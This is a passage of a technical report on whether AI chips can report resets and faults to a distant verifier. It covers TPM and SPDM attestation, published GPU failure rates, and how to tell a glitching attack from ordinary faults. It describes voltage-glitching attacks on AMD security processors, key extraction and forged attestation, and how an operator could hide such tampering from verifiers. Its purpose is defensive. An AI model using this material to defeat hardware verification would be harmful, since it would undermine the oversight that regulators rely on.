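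The count also means little unless the verifier knows how the detector was set. Software with secure access can adjust the sensitivity of the RP2350's detectors, and at the two lowest levels they registered nothing while up to 14 percent of glitches succeeded. On a newer chip family, Nordic Semiconductor lets developers disable the detectors for debugging. A count of zero could therefore mean that nobody attacked the chip or that the detector was disabled. Unless the manufacturer fixes the detector's settings permanently, the chip would have to report them along with the count, including any change since the last report.

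## Which of these records reach a distant verifier in signed form?

Signed reports are common in data centers, but they are mostly designed to prove which firmware a machine runs, not how often it has failed. The clearest exception is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in many computers and servers that stores keys and signs reports about how the machine started.

### The TPM's reset count

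While a computer starts, its firmware computes a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of each program before running it, and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM combines it with the current value of a Platform Configuration Register (PCR):

new PCR value = hash(old PCR value followed by the new fingerprint)

Software can add to a PCR but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on everything the firmware sent and the order in which it was sent. A signed report of the PCR values is called a quote. A verifier who receives the quote and the full list of fingerprints can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the signed value. This makes the list an attested log, however long it is.

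According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), every quote also contains four values that are related to restarts.

| Value | When it changes | When it returns to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reset count | The machine starts and the TPM has lost its previous state, as in an ordinary reboot | When somebody clears the TPM |
| Restart count | The machine wakes from sleep or hibernation, or begins a new chain of measurements without rebooting | At every counted reset |
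| Clock | Every millisecond while the TPM runs; software can also set it forward | When somebody clears the TPM |
| Safe flag | Off after an unclean shutdown, on again when the TPM next saves its clock | Not a count |

The reset count exists to expose hidden reboots. Without it, an operator could get a quote while the machine was in a trusted state, run something forbidden, reboot, and get a second quote that looked just like the first.

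Since these counts could help someone track a particular machine, the TPM normally disguises them by adding a secret number that stays the same for the life of the signing key. Suppose one quote gives a reset count of 3,000,000,112 and the next, signed with the same key, gives 3,000,000,118. The verifier can tell that the machine restarted six times between the two quotes, but not how many times it has restarted in total. The TPM signs the true counts when it uses certain keys that serve to identify it.

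The safe flag is less useful. After an unclean shutdown, the clock resumes from its last saved value and may repeat times it has already reported, so the flag stays off until the next save, which can take up to about 70 minutes. An operator who wanted to hide a crash could wait until the flag was on again before requesting a quote.

### Resets that the TPM misses

When a TPM starts, a hardware signal resets it, and then the computer's startup firmware sends it a startup command. The reset count rises only on what the Trusted Computing Group calls a "successful" TPM Reset, which includes the startup command, so a reset that never gets as far as this command isn't counted.

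The TPM's reset count leaves out most of the resets in a glitching attack on a security processor, because the startup firmware never runs in the failed attempts. An average attack on the Zen 2 chip, with 578 attempts, would raise the count by one, for the attempt that succeeded. The TPM is part of the host computer, so resetting only a GPU would not change the count.

The TPM is better suited to recording undervolting. If a lowered voltage crashes a running server, the next complete start raises the TPM's reset count. Zimmerman writes in *tpm*, a change to the Linux kernel, that losing power without a shutdown command also raises a second TPM counter, which locks the user out when it gets too high. But a standard quote does not include this second counter.

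Failed starts might leave an indirect trace in the TPM's clock. The TPM saves the clock only periodically, and some models return to the last saved value at every hardware reset. If each glitching attempt also reset the TPM before its next save, the clock would hardly advance during the half hour that the average Zen 2 attack takes, and the next quote would show it about half an hour slow. However, the clock also falls behind in any power cut, and system software is expected to set it forward afterwards, which would remove the trace.

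An operator can also set the reset count to zero by clearing the TPM, as people do when a computer changes owners. The owner's old signing keys then stop working, so the verifier would notice a change but couldn't tell whether the TPM was cleared for a routine reason. A count meant to reveal tampering by the owner should not have a command that resets it to zero.

In its analysis of the clock, the Trusted Computing Group assumes that nobody physically attacks the TPM. An operator could do so, for example by resetting the TPM separately from the processor. These details come from the 2019 edition, and the current one is version 185 from March 2026, according to the group's *TPM 2.0 Library*.

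### Why reports leave out changing values

In most attestation, the verifier checks that the fingerprints a machine reports match the correct ones the manufacturer has published. This works for firmware, which should be identical on every healthy machine, but a reset count has no single correct value.

Firmware developers therefore leave such values out. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide for an open-source version of PC startup firmware, discusses a table that the firmware uses to describe the computer's hardware to the operating system. The firmware should send only parts of this table to the TPM, because other parts contain values that update automatically, such as the voltage and a reset count. Including them could change the PCR from one start to the next even though nobody had altered anything.

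To use a reset count, a verifier must compare it with the same chip's previous report, which means keeping a history for every chip. This is more work than checking a fingerprint against an approved list, but it is not difficult for a regulator who already keeps a register of chips.

### Device reports under SPDM

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard protocol for asking a device, such as a network card or an accelerator, to identify itself and report its state. The industry body DMTF maintains SPDM and has announced that the international standards organizations ISO and IEC adopted version 1.3.1 (DMTF, 2026).

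Version 1.4.0 of DMTF's *SPDM Specification* defines measurement types for the boot ROM, changeable firmware, hardware and firmware configuration, version numbers, and cumulative hashes like those in a PCR. It has no type for resets, failed starts, machine-check errors or voltage faults.

The closest thing to a record of tampering concerns debug mode, which lets an engineer inspect or control the inside of a chip. A device can report whether debug mode is active, whether it has been active since the last reset, and whether its more invasive form has been active at any time since the chip left manufacturing. The last is a lasting, signed record of something an operator might prefer to hide, as a record of past glitches would be. However, support is optional, and the record shows only whether the mode was active, not how many times.

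Manufacturers could add a reset count without waiting for a new standard. SPDM lets them assign most of the measurement numbers as they wish, and each response can include up to 1,024 bytes of the manufacturer's own data. A four-byte count would fit in that space, and the signature would cover it.

A host can ask for several measurements and request one signature over the whole exchange. If it sends a different kind of message in between, the exchange starts again and the signature no longer covers the earlier answers, so the verifier must make sure that the signed part includes the reset count. Some devices also can't take fresh measurements while they are running. The host has to reset them first, so every check would add a reset to the count.

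### NVIDIA's reports

NVIDIA uses SPDM for attestation. NVIDIA (2025) describes network devices that support version 1.1 of the protocol and can sign their measurements. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives measurements for the ConnectX-9 network card, including a firmware version number and hashes of the firmware and its configuration. None of these records a fault. NVIDIA also publishes files of reference values to compare measurements against, but a reset count would not fit in such a file because the count changes over time.

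These measurements are from a network card, and NVIDIA's GPUs may sign more. The H100, from 2022, was NVIDIA's first GPU with confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server. A GPU report could contain a tamper or reset field among the manufacturer's own data. A verifier would need NVIDIA to publish the exact meaning of every field, including when the GPU updates it and whether anything can restore an earlier value.

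The GPU's own report may not be enough either. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, found that most designs that protect programs on a GPU rely on a protected area of the main processor to guard the GPU's driver. If an attacker can forge the main processor's reports, the verifier can't be sure this protection exists, even if the GPU is intact.

### AMD's reports

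With SEV-SNP, the newest version of AMD's memory encryption, a virtual machine can request a signed report from the security processor at any time. Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), the Berlin team that glitched the three Epyc chips, describe the report's contents in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*: a fingerprint of the virtual machine's initial state, information about the host, and up to 512 bits of the virtual machine's own data. The signing key also depends on the version numbers of the firmware and microcode. The paper mentions no field for resets, failed starts, machine-check errors or voltage events.

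The virtual machine could use its 512 bits for a fingerprint of an error log, but it would have to get the log from the host, which the operator controls. The signature would then prove that the virtual machine supplied the fingerprint and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the log was accurate.

Intel's SGX reports come closer on voltage, but cover only whether software voltage control is on.

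### Caliptra's misleading reset counters

Caliptra, the open security-processor design, has a command that returns a signed quote of its PCRs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.0* lists 32 "reset counters" in the response. These count resets of the individual PCRs, not of the chip, and they go up when software sends a command to raise them. The specification describes the signature as covering only the PCR values and the verifier's random number, so the operator could presumably change the counters before they reach the verifier.

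Caliptra has some information about its own resets. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1 of the boot ROM, describes separate startup procedures for cold, warm and update resets, and another for unknown or spurious resets. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes a companion controller that chooses its startup procedure based on a register that holds the reason for the reset. In the 1.0 design, none of this information reaches the signed quote. Caliptra also keeps an internal log of the fingerprints it adds to its PCRs at startup, but it loses this log in a cold reset. If the firmware hangs or crashes, it leaves unsigned diagnostic information in registers that the rest of the chip can read.

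A distant verifier could see one reaction to a fault. If the firmware finds that Caliptra was reset in the middle of an operation, it disables attestation because the internal state may be corrupt. It erases the secrets behind its signing key, and every later report fails verification until the next cold reset. A glitch that interrupted an operation could therefore cause invalid reports, but the operator could restore valid ones by turning the power off and on.

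| Report | Main contents | Resets and faults covered |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | PCR values, clock, TPM firmware version | Complete starts of the host computer |
| SPDM measurements | Firmware, configuration, debug history | No standard type, but manufacturers can add their own |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-9 | Firmware version, hashes of firmware and configuration | None of these |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Initial state of the virtual machine, host information | None that Buhren and colleagues mention |
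| Caliptra 1.0 quote | PCR values | None |

### Forged reports

Adding a count to one of these reports would not be enough, because a successful glitch can give the attacker control of the processor that signs them. Buhren and colleagues demonstrated two ways to exploit this.

In one attack, the attacker replaces AMD's firmware on the security processor with an altered version that can decrypt a customer's virtual machine. The fingerprint in the attestation report stays the same because it describes the virtual machine, not this firmware. The signing key is also genuine, so the report passes the customer's checks and gives no sign that the firmware was replaced.

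In the other case, the attacker extracts the signing keys and can then forge reports anywhere, without further access to the chip. Buhren and colleagues proved they had extracted the keys by signing their paper's title with them. An attacker can glitch any suitable AMD chip in a laboratory and then use its keys against customers in a distant data center. A verifier who knows exactly which chips to expect can reject reports signed with another chip's keys, but this doesn't prevent the attacker from using keys extracted from one of the expected chips.

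AMD had designed its newer keys so that a firmware update would make stolen ones useless. Each chip starts with a secret for version 255, the highest possible version number. To get the secret for a lower version v, the chip applies a hash function 255 − v times. The hash is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, so a thief who steals the secret for version 3 can calculate the secrets for versions 2, 1 and 0, but not for version 4. The real scheme repeats this for several version numbers in turn.

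The glitching attack defeats this scheme because the attacker chooses the version number. Buhren and colleagues gave their false firmware the version number 255, and the boot ROM provided the corresponding secrets. They could then calculate valid keys for every version, including those AMD had not yet released, so no firmware update can replace those keys.

Buhren and colleagues propose deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. Altered firmware would then get a different key, and its reports would fail verification. A related technique, called DICE, is part of Caliptra. However, every change to the firmware would create a new key, and the chip could no longer return to older versions. The proposal also depends on the boot ROM calculating the hash correctly, which a glitch might prevent. Even if it works, it protects the keys but doesn't record how many attempts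 the attacker made.

### Evidence from before the attack succeeded

Once an attacker controls the signing processor, nothing it signs is trustworthy, including its records of past events. Evidence of earlier failed attempts survives only if it has already left the chip or is stored where the compromised processor can't change it.

If a chip restarts normally after 200 failed attempts and sends a report with the new count, a later success can't retract that report. But the operator decides when the chip restarts normally and controls the network cable, so an operator attacking the chip would keep it from reporting until the attack had succeeded. The average attack on each of the AMD chips took less than an hour, so it would fit between two daily reports.

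The verifier could ask for reports at short, unpredictable intervals, for instance every ten minutes on average. A chip that kept resetting would miss some of them. But reports also go missing for many innocent reasons, such as maintenance or a network failure, and a missing report doesn't show how many times the chip reset.

So the count has to stay on the chip, in a separate circuit that the security processor can read but cannot lower. Even then, a compromised processor could sign a false count, and an attacker with the extracted key could sign one on another computer. An inspector could still read the true count from the chip itself, but a distant verifier could not.

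One solution is to give the counting circuit its own signing key, so that an attacker has to defeat two circuits. Another is to make the security processor's signing key depend on the count, by running AMD's hash chain in the opposite direction. The counting circuit would hold a starting secret that no other part of the chip could read. At each reset, it would raise the count to n, hash the secret n times, and give the security processor only the result. An attacker who took over the processor at count 622 could calculate the keys for later counts but not earlier ones, a property called forward security. The attacker could therefore overstate the number of resets but not understate it.

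The manufacturer would know the starting secret, so it could publish the public key for each count. AMD already runs a similar service, where customers can get a certificate for a given chip and set of firmware versions.

### Two reports, one week apart

A hypothetical AI chip has a counter that goes up at every reset, before the boot ROM makes any check. On Monday, the verifier receives a signed report with a count of 41 and stores the count with the chip's identity.

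During the week, the operator restarts the chip three times for maintenance. The operator also glitches it and succeeds on attempt 578, the average number of attempts needed on AMD's Zen 2 chip. The three restarts and 578 attempts raise the count from 41 to 622. The operator now controls the security processor and wants the next report to look normal.

| How the chip counts and signs | Count in the second report | Apparent resets |
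|---|---|---|
| Counts only complete starts, as a TPM does, and the attacker can't change the count | 45 | 4 |
| Counts every reset, but the stolen key can sign any count | 44, or whatever the attacker chooses | 3 |
| Counts every reset, and the key depends on the count | At least 622 | At least 581 |

In the first case, the verifier sees one more restart than the operator admits to, which would hardly justify an inspection. In the second, the numbers match. In the third, the verifier sees 578 resets that the operator has to explain.

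The verifier should also reject any count lower than 41, since a working counter never goes down. The attacker's firmware could still give false information in the second report about what the chip had been computing or where it was, but it could not hide that an unusual number of resets had come before the report.

### Existing parts and missing ones

Several parts of this design already exist. Besides its reset count, a TPM can hold counters that never decrease, even if someone deletes one and recreates it under the same name. It can also sign their values. These counters increase only when software sends a command, so they can't count resets that happen before any software runs.

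The Trusted Computing Group also describes a trade-off between storage wear and accuracy that any permanent counter would face. To avoid wearing out its storage, a TPM can keep a fast-changing counter in ordinary memory and save it only occasionally. After an unclean loss of power, it raises the counter to the highest value it could have reached. In the specification's example, the counter jumps from 95,137 to 98,303, so it never goes backward, but one power failure adds 3,166 events that may never have happened. This would make a count of attacks unreliable, so the chip would have to save every increase immediately.

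A glitch detector could supply a second count. Buhren and colleagues mention an NVIDIA patent for a detector whose circuits sit in separate power domains and monitor each other's voltage. The patent doesn't show that NVIDIA has built this detector into its data-center GPUs.

The complete design is still a proposal, as none of the specifications described here includes a count that rises before the boot ROM's first check and that a compromised processor cannot understate. Manufacturers could probably add a simpler count to existing chips through a firmware update, since SPDM has room for it. That count would include crashes from undervolting if the chip restarted properly afterwards. Counting failed glitch attempts at boot would require a hardware change, so chips already in data centers would never have this protection.

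## What do ordinary faults in AI data centers look like?

A signed reset count is useful only if the verifier knows how many times a chip resets when nobody is attacking it. No operator seems to have published that figure for AI chips, but several have published how often their AI servers fail and how they got them running again, which allows a rough estimate.

The studies cover different numbers of servers, or nodes, over different periods. The easiest common unit is the node-day, which is one server running for one day. If 100 servers have two failures in ten days, the rate is one failure per 500 node-days.

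### Two and a half years of errors on Delta

The most detailed public fault counts come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that researchers across the United States use for science and machine learning. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) searched the system logs of 106 servers with NVIDIA A100 GPUs over 895 days, and of 152 servers with newer H100 GPUs over 146 days. The servers hold 1,056 GPUs in total. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), covered 855 days and 1,168 GPUs, including a less powerful model that the later version leaves out.

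The counts cover serious Xid errors and exclude two kinds that usually come from users' own programs.

| Error | A100: count | A100: node-days per error | H100: count | H100: node-days per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid memory access (MMU error) | 8,863 | 11 | 1,737 | 13 |
| GPU system processor not responding | 3,857 | 25 | 3 | 7,400 |
| Faulty link between GPUs (NVLink) | 1,922 | 49 | 0 | – |
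| No contact with the power management unit | 77 | 1,230 | 0 | – |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 34 | 2,790 | 24 | 925 |
| Memory error that the GPU failed to contain | 11 | 8,620 | 19 | 1,170 |
| GPU fallen off the bus | 10 | 9,490 | 0 | – |

The totals, which include a few recovery events, are 14,821 errors on the A100s (one per 6.4 node-days) and 1,821 on the H100s (one per 12 node-days). More than half of the A100 errors and 95 percent of the H100 errors are invalid memory accesses. A bug in a user's program can cause these, so they are weak evidence about the hardware.

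The GPU system processor (GSP) is a small processor inside the GPU that takes over some of the driver's work from the host computer. If it doesn't answer a request in time, the driver logs a GSP error. On the A100s, over 99 percent of these errors either recurred or left the GPU unusable, and nearly all came without an earlier error as a warning. Delta's engineers saw them mostly during heavy machine-learning benchmarks, and firmware bugs can cause them too. In one case a GSP error ended a user's job, and the engineers needed almost a day to clear the server of other jobs and reboot it.

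A failed attack might leave the same message, since undervolting could easily make a small processor stop answering. The message would be very weak evidence of an attack on an A100, but it would be unusual on Delta's H100s, which had three such errors in about 22,000 node-days. Cui and colleagues attribute the lower error rate to newer drivers and to a design that joins the GPU and the main processor in one module, so H100s in ordinary servers may have more of these errors. A verifier would need separate error rates for each chip model, and probably for each major driver version.

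The A100 count also seems to overstate the number of separate faults. There were 3,857 GSP errors, but only 31 user jobs ran into one. Some errors must have hit idle GPUs, but the A100s were busy about half the time. Most likely, a fairly small number of stuck GPUs repeated the message until somebody reset them.

Cui and colleagues estimate that a GPU server was available 99.4 percent of the time with A100s and 99.3 percent with H100s, which means nine or ten minutes of downtime a day. The earlier version of the paper gave 99.5 percent. These estimates are cautious because they assume that every counted error takes a server out of service. GPU faults actually caused 5,700 node-hours of downtime, or about 0.2 percent of the total.

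That downtime also limits how many resets could have happened. An average repair took 0.88 hours on the A100 servers and 2.2 hours on the H100 servers, so 5,700 hours could include at most about 6,500 repairs, or one per 18 node-days. If each repair involved one reset, a server would take over 28 years to reset 578 times, the average for an attack on AMD's Zen 2 chip. Planned maintenance would add resets, but probably not enough to change the comparison much.

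New machines are less reliable. While Delta was in testing, errors occurred about ten times as often as in regular operation, because engineers were still replacing bad parts and fixing software.

### How repeated errors become one

A single fault can fill a log with copies of the same message, so Cui and colleagues merged repeats before counting errors. Their program goes through each GPU's messages in time order and merges identical messages if each comes within five seconds of the one before. It records each merged group as one error, with a start time and a duration. After a longer gap, the next copy counts as a new error.

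Suppose identical messages arrive at 0, 3, 7, 11 and 20 seconds. The program counts two errors, one lasting 11 seconds and one of a single message. The first can last longer than five seconds because the program measures each gap from the previous message, not from the start of the burst. In the earlier version, Cui and colleagues tried windows of between 5 and 20 seconds and saw no notable difference.

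The most extreme burst came in May 2022, during testing, when a GPU failed to contain a memory error and repeated the error message for 17 days. This produced over a million duplicate log lines, roughly one every 1.5 seconds. Nobody was monitoring for this kind of error, so nobody reset the GPU. The later version reports no similar burst in regular operation.

A verifier counting log lines would have found a million events on a chip that had not been reset. Merging repeated messages corrects this, but it could also hide an attack. The Berlin team's glitches on AMD's chips came 3.14 seconds apart. If every failed attempt left the same message, Delta's method would merge 578 of them into one error lasting half an hour. A log meant to reveal attacks should therefore include a direct count of resets, so that verifiers don't have to infer them from merged error messages.

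### Failure rates in training clusters

Delta runs many small jobs for many users. Companies that train large language models run one job across hundreds or thousands of servers. A single failure usually stops the whole job, so these companies keep track of what went wrong.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean cluster of 63 servers with 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which trained a language model in late 2025. Lablup makes the software that managed the cluster. Sixty servers worked on the training job and three were spares. Over 55 days, the operators recorded 17 failures, or one per 204 server-days. Five were faulty links between GPUs, two were memory errors, two were GPUs that lost their connection to the server ("fell off the bus"), one was an unresponsive GPU System Processor (GSP), and two were unreachable servers. The other five were problems such as slow performance.

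The best-known older case is Meta's training of Llama 3, its 2024 language model. According to Lablup, the training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. If all the GPUs ran throughout, in servers (nodes) of eight, that is one interruption per 264 node-days.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one per 435 node-days. At 100,000 GPUs, they report a failure every 18 minutes. With eight GPUs per server, this is one per 156 node-days, almost three times the smaller job's rate. A larger job needs more network equipment, which may explain part of the difference.

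| Fleet | What counts as one event | Node-days per event | GPU-days per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | Serious Xid error, after merging | 6.4 | 27 |
| Delta, A100 | The same, without invalid memory accesses | 16 | 67 |
| Delta, H100 | Serious Xid error, after merging | 12 | 49 |
| Delta, H100 | The same, without invalid memory accesses | 264 | 1,060 |
| South Korean cluster, B200 | Recorded failure | 204 | 1,630 |
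| Llama 3, H100 | Unexpected interruption of training | 264 | 2,110 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruption of training | 435 | 3,480 |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs | Failure that stops training | 156 | 1,250 |

The last column matters most for an attack on a single chip. At the B200 rate, a GPU is involved in a failure about once every four and a half years. That rate overstates how often the chip itself fails, because some of the 17 failures had nothing to do with a GPU.

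### What counts as a failure

The highest and lowest rates in the table differ by a factor of almost 70, mostly because the studies count different things. The Delta study counts error messages, whether or not anything stopped working. The Meta study counts interruptions of a training job, so it leaves out errors on idle servers and errors that the job survived.

Even within one cluster, the failure rate depends on how failures are counted. Lablup first counted 17 failures, but when it went through its records again and listed each affected server separately, it counted 21, spread over 14 periods of downtime. The cluster had one failure per 204 node-days by the first count, one per 165 by the second, and one per 248 if each period of downtime counts as a single failure.

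A count based on error messages also misses failures that produce none. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, studied two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100 GPUs in total over 11 months. The clusters' servers run automatic health checks every five minutes, including one that detects a failed connection between a GPU and its host. In 57 percent of the cases this check detected on the larger cluster, and 37 percent on the smaller one, the GPU had not logged the matching Xid error. In the South Korean cluster, one GPU had to be replaced because its host no longer recognized it, although it had never reported an Xid error.

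The cause can also be difficult to find. In a large training job, the GPUs constantly exchange results, and a GPU that waits several minutes for the others reports a timeout. Kokolis and colleagues point out that this GPU may be working perfectly while another is stuck loading data. Timeouts of this kind caused 9 percent of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) uses the term "implicit" for failures without a clear signal, such as jobs that hang, slow down or produce invalid numbers.

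Ordinary failures also tend to come without warning. Lablup compared several hundred measurements, such as temperature and network traffic, for ten GPU failures with a known time and place. No measurement stood out consistently, and in many cases the readings changed only at the moment of failure. A verifier therefore can't treat a sudden failure on an apparently healthy chip as a sign of an attack.

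### Servers that fail again and again

An average failure rate isn't enough, because not all server failures are random. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a program for simulating failures in AI clusters, distinguishes random failures from systematic ones and describes the systematic ones as often more serious because they may crash the same servers repeatedly.

The ten B200 failures that Lablup traced to a server occurred on seven servers. One server failed on October 20, November 9 and November 29, and another failed twice in one day, both times within an hour of starting training. If ten failures fell on 63 servers at random, the chance that at least one server would have three or more is about 3 percent. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by silent data corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers. The investigations took several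 hours to several days.

Over 73 days, three of the 63 B200 servers accounted for more than half of all the times a server was left out of a training job. Operators made most of these exclusions deliberately, by giving the servers small jobs of their own, often because the servers seemed slow. None of the three is among the seven servers with traced Xid failures. A server that operators often exclude may therefore have a normal reset count.

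One defective server can stop a large job repeatedly if the scheduler keeps assigning work to it, a problem Kokolis and colleagues describe as "restart loops". To prevent this, their scheduler removes a server when it fails a serious health check and returns it only when all checks pass. In a well-run data center, repeated failures on one chip should therefore end quickly and leave a repair record that explains them. But an operator could use such a repair as cover for glitching the chip.

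### Which bursts reset a chip

Several ordinary events produce bursts that might look like an attack in a log, but only some of them reset anything.

| Source | What the log shows | Does it reset the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| One fault that repeats its message | Up to a million lines over days | No, until somebody resets the chip to end it |
| Automatic job retries | A new start of the training software every 10 or 11 minutes | Not by themselves |
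| Invalid memory access | One or more errors and a failed job | Usually not |
| GPU hang or lost connection | A serious error, then a repair | Usually once |
| Firmware or driver update | Restarts on many servers, usually planned | Often, a small number of times |
| Power disturbance | Many servers failing at once | Yes, if the voltage falls far enough |
| Boot loop | The same incomplete start over and over | Yes, on every pass |

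Job retries are the best documented. On the B200 cluster, software restarted a failed training job after about ten minutes. Lablup found 12 chains of retries totaling 73 attempts, with a median gap of 11 minutes between attempts. Training resumed in four of the chains. One job trained successfully for 25 hours and then failed 30 times in a row, which would take about five and a half hours at the median gap. In another case, retries failed for hours because replacement hardware lacked a valid software licence.

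A retry restarts the training program from its last saved state. The GPU stays powered and its firmware doesn't need to restart, so a chip's own counter could remain unchanged through all 30 failures, while the job scheduler's log would look alarming. This may change, because Lablup suggests that software should reset the GPU before retrying after certain errors. If an operator reset the GPU before every retry, the same chain would add 30 real resets.

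Operators also disagree about which errors need a reset, so two honest operators with identical hardware could report quite different reset counts. Lablup follows NVIDIA's classification, under which a contained memory error requires only restarting the program, a GSP or link error requires resetting the GPU, and a GPU that has fallen off the bus requires rebooting the server. By that rule, at least eight of the 17 B200 failures needed a reset or reboot, a rate of at least one per 433 node-days. On Delta, however, a contained memory error on an H100 led to a reboot within about two minutes.

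Updates are less well documented. Host maintenance caused 42 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, or about one per 7,000 node-days, but that count would not include maintenance between jobs. On Delta, an urgent security update to the GPU driver can require a reboot of the whole system. An update may restart a server more than once, but it should affect every server that receives it in roughly the same way.

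Power disturbances also affect many servers at once. Delta had eight system-wide outages over 855 days, and Cui and colleagues trace one to power fluctuations from a tornado. Of the others, three came from the network, two from the file system and two from maintenance. None came from a GPU error. A brief dip in grid power may never reach the chips, because server power supplies store enough energy to bridge very short gaps.

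A boot loop is the most similar of these events to a glitching campaign. A server starts, fails at some step, restarts and fails again, perhaps because of a bad firmware image or a faulty part. There seem to be no public figures on how often this happens to AI servers or how long it lasts. A hypothetical server that takes five minutes to reach the failing step would restart 144 times in 12 hours if nobody intervened. That is far more restarts than any other ordinary fault in the table would cause, and more than some successful attacks need.

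### Machine checks, brownouts and unexplained reboots

None of the published studies gives a rate of machine-check errors for the CPUs in AI servers, though these records matter most for detecting an attack. Delta's counts cover only GPUs. Meta lists two training interruptions from faulty system memory, but its list wouldn't include corrected errors, which don't interrupt training. Undervolting tends to produce corrected errors first.

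No public study appears to count brownout resets in AI data centers. The Delta tornado shows that power problems happen, but not how many chips dropped below their voltage threshold or what those chips recorded. An operator could therefore explain away a series of voltage faults as normal for the site, and a verifier would have no published figure to check that claim against.

For unexplained failures there are a few indirect counts.

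| Fleet | Event | Number | Node-days per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean cluster, B200 | Failure of unknown cause | 4 | 866 |
| Delta, H100 | Server froze before the driver could log an error | 9 | 2,470 |
| Delta, A100 | Server froze before the driver could log an error | 27 | 3,510 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruption classed as a system reboot | 38 | 7,760 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruption of unknown cause | 7 | 42,100 |

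The Meta figures are based on the assumption that the average rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day applies to all 678 interruptions. Another 39 came from faults in the operating system's kernel. Salpekar and colleagues say that kernel faults and freezes were usually temporary and that a reboot fixed them, but that hardware, software or an unusual workload could have caused them. Even an operator with full access to the machines therefore has no firm explanation for many of these reboots.

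These events are rare, however. Even at the highest rate in the table, a fleet of 1,000 servers would have slightly more than one unexplained failure a day, and each server would have one about every two years. But the rates are based on small numbers, and three of the five rows come from fleets with fewer than 200 servers.

A glitch at boot would show up as a failed start, but the only related figure covers GPUs that never recovered. Cui and colleagues report that Delta replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days because they would not start, or one per 100,000 GPU-days. A failed glitch does no lasting damage, so the chip usually starts normally the next time. Nobody seems to have published how often healthy AI chips fail to start once and then start normally.

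## Which patterns would separate an attack from ordinary faults?

Even with a complete, unaltered record of a chip's resets, errors and voltages, a verifier would have to recognize an attack by its pattern, because no entry would identify it as one. Seven features are worth checking, but ordinary faults can produce each of them.

| Feature of an attack | Ordinary fault that imitates it | Record that might separate them |
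|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of resets | Boot loop | Length of the loop and the repair that ended it |
| Regular spacing | Automatic restarts by a timer or scheduler | The component that triggered each reset |
| Every start stops in the boot ROM | Corrupted firmware or a faulty flash chip | The key or firmware that the chip rejected |
| One chip affected, neighbors healthy | Defective chip | The chip's errors in earlier and later months |
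| Voltage drop without a matching load or supply event | Failing regulator or loose connector on one board | Voltage under the same load on other days |
| Corrected errors shortly before a crash | Ageing chip or memory | Whether the errors stop without a repair |
| Good health afterwards | Temporary software or firmware fault | Number of resets before the recovery |

### Resets, rhythm and boot stage

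A reset count in the hundreds is the most telling of the seven patterns, because a boot loop seems to be the only ordinary fault that causes so many resets. But attackers are getting better at keeping the count low. On two of their three test programs, Hossain and colleagues needed 2 to 85 times fewer attempts than standard search methods did.

The Berlin team's attempts were 3.14 seconds apart, give or take 2 milliseconds. The board's reset limit set this interval, so a boot loop that restarted the same board as fast as possible could have almost the same one. Ordinary software can also produce regular gaps. On the South Korean B200 cluster, half of all automatic retries came 10 to 11 minutes after the previous attempt, according to Lablup, while the gaps before manual restarts ranged from 0 to 430 minutes. Regular spacing therefore suggests that a machine is restarting the chip, but it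 doesn't show who programmed the machine.

An attacker can also easily make the timing of attempts irregular. Adding a random pause of up to a minute before each attempt would lengthen the average attack on AMD's Zen 2 chip from half an hour to a little over five hours.

The boot stage at which a start fails is more informative. In the Berlin team's attack, every failed start stopped in the boot ROM, before the chip loaded any more firmware. But Buhren and colleagues got the same result without a glitch by changing a single bit of the key in flash memory. A worn-out flash chip or a botched update could therefore stop every start at the same point.

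If the boot ROM recorded the key it had rejected, the verifier could often tell these cases apart. A flash error changes a few bits of the manufacturer's key, while an attacker's own key would differ from it in about half the bits. But a technician who accidentally installs firmware with a test key would look like an attacker, and the test would miss an attack that leaves the manufacturer's key in place.

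### One sick chip among healthy ones

In a large training job, dozens of servers do the same work at the same time, so each server can be compared with the others. Lablup used this comparison to study ten GPU failures. In one, the affected server's count of interrupts (signals that make the processor pause to handle an event) fell from about 300,000 per half minute to between 70,000 and 100,000, while the other servers' counts stayed steady.

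Such a comparison can identify the affected server and rule out causes that hit many machines at once, such as a power disturbance or a bad update, but it can't rule out a defective chip. Cui and colleagues report that a single GPU on Delta produced 99 percent of the roughly 38,900 memory errors that the hardware failed to contain. Some ordinary faults also spread to neighboring GPUs. Of 2,987 errors on the links between GPUs, 418 affected at least two.

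A verifier can make the same comparison for voltage by checking whether a drop coincides with a jump in the chip's own power draw or with a drop on other boards that share its supply. If neither happened, the cause is probably local, but it could be a failing regulator rather than an attack.

A GPU might also run at a clock speed that doesn't suit its voltage without being attacked. This could happen when communication with its power management unit fails, which can leave the GPU unable to change its clock speed. Cui and colleagues counted 128 of these communication failures, and an invalid memory access followed 82 percent of them.

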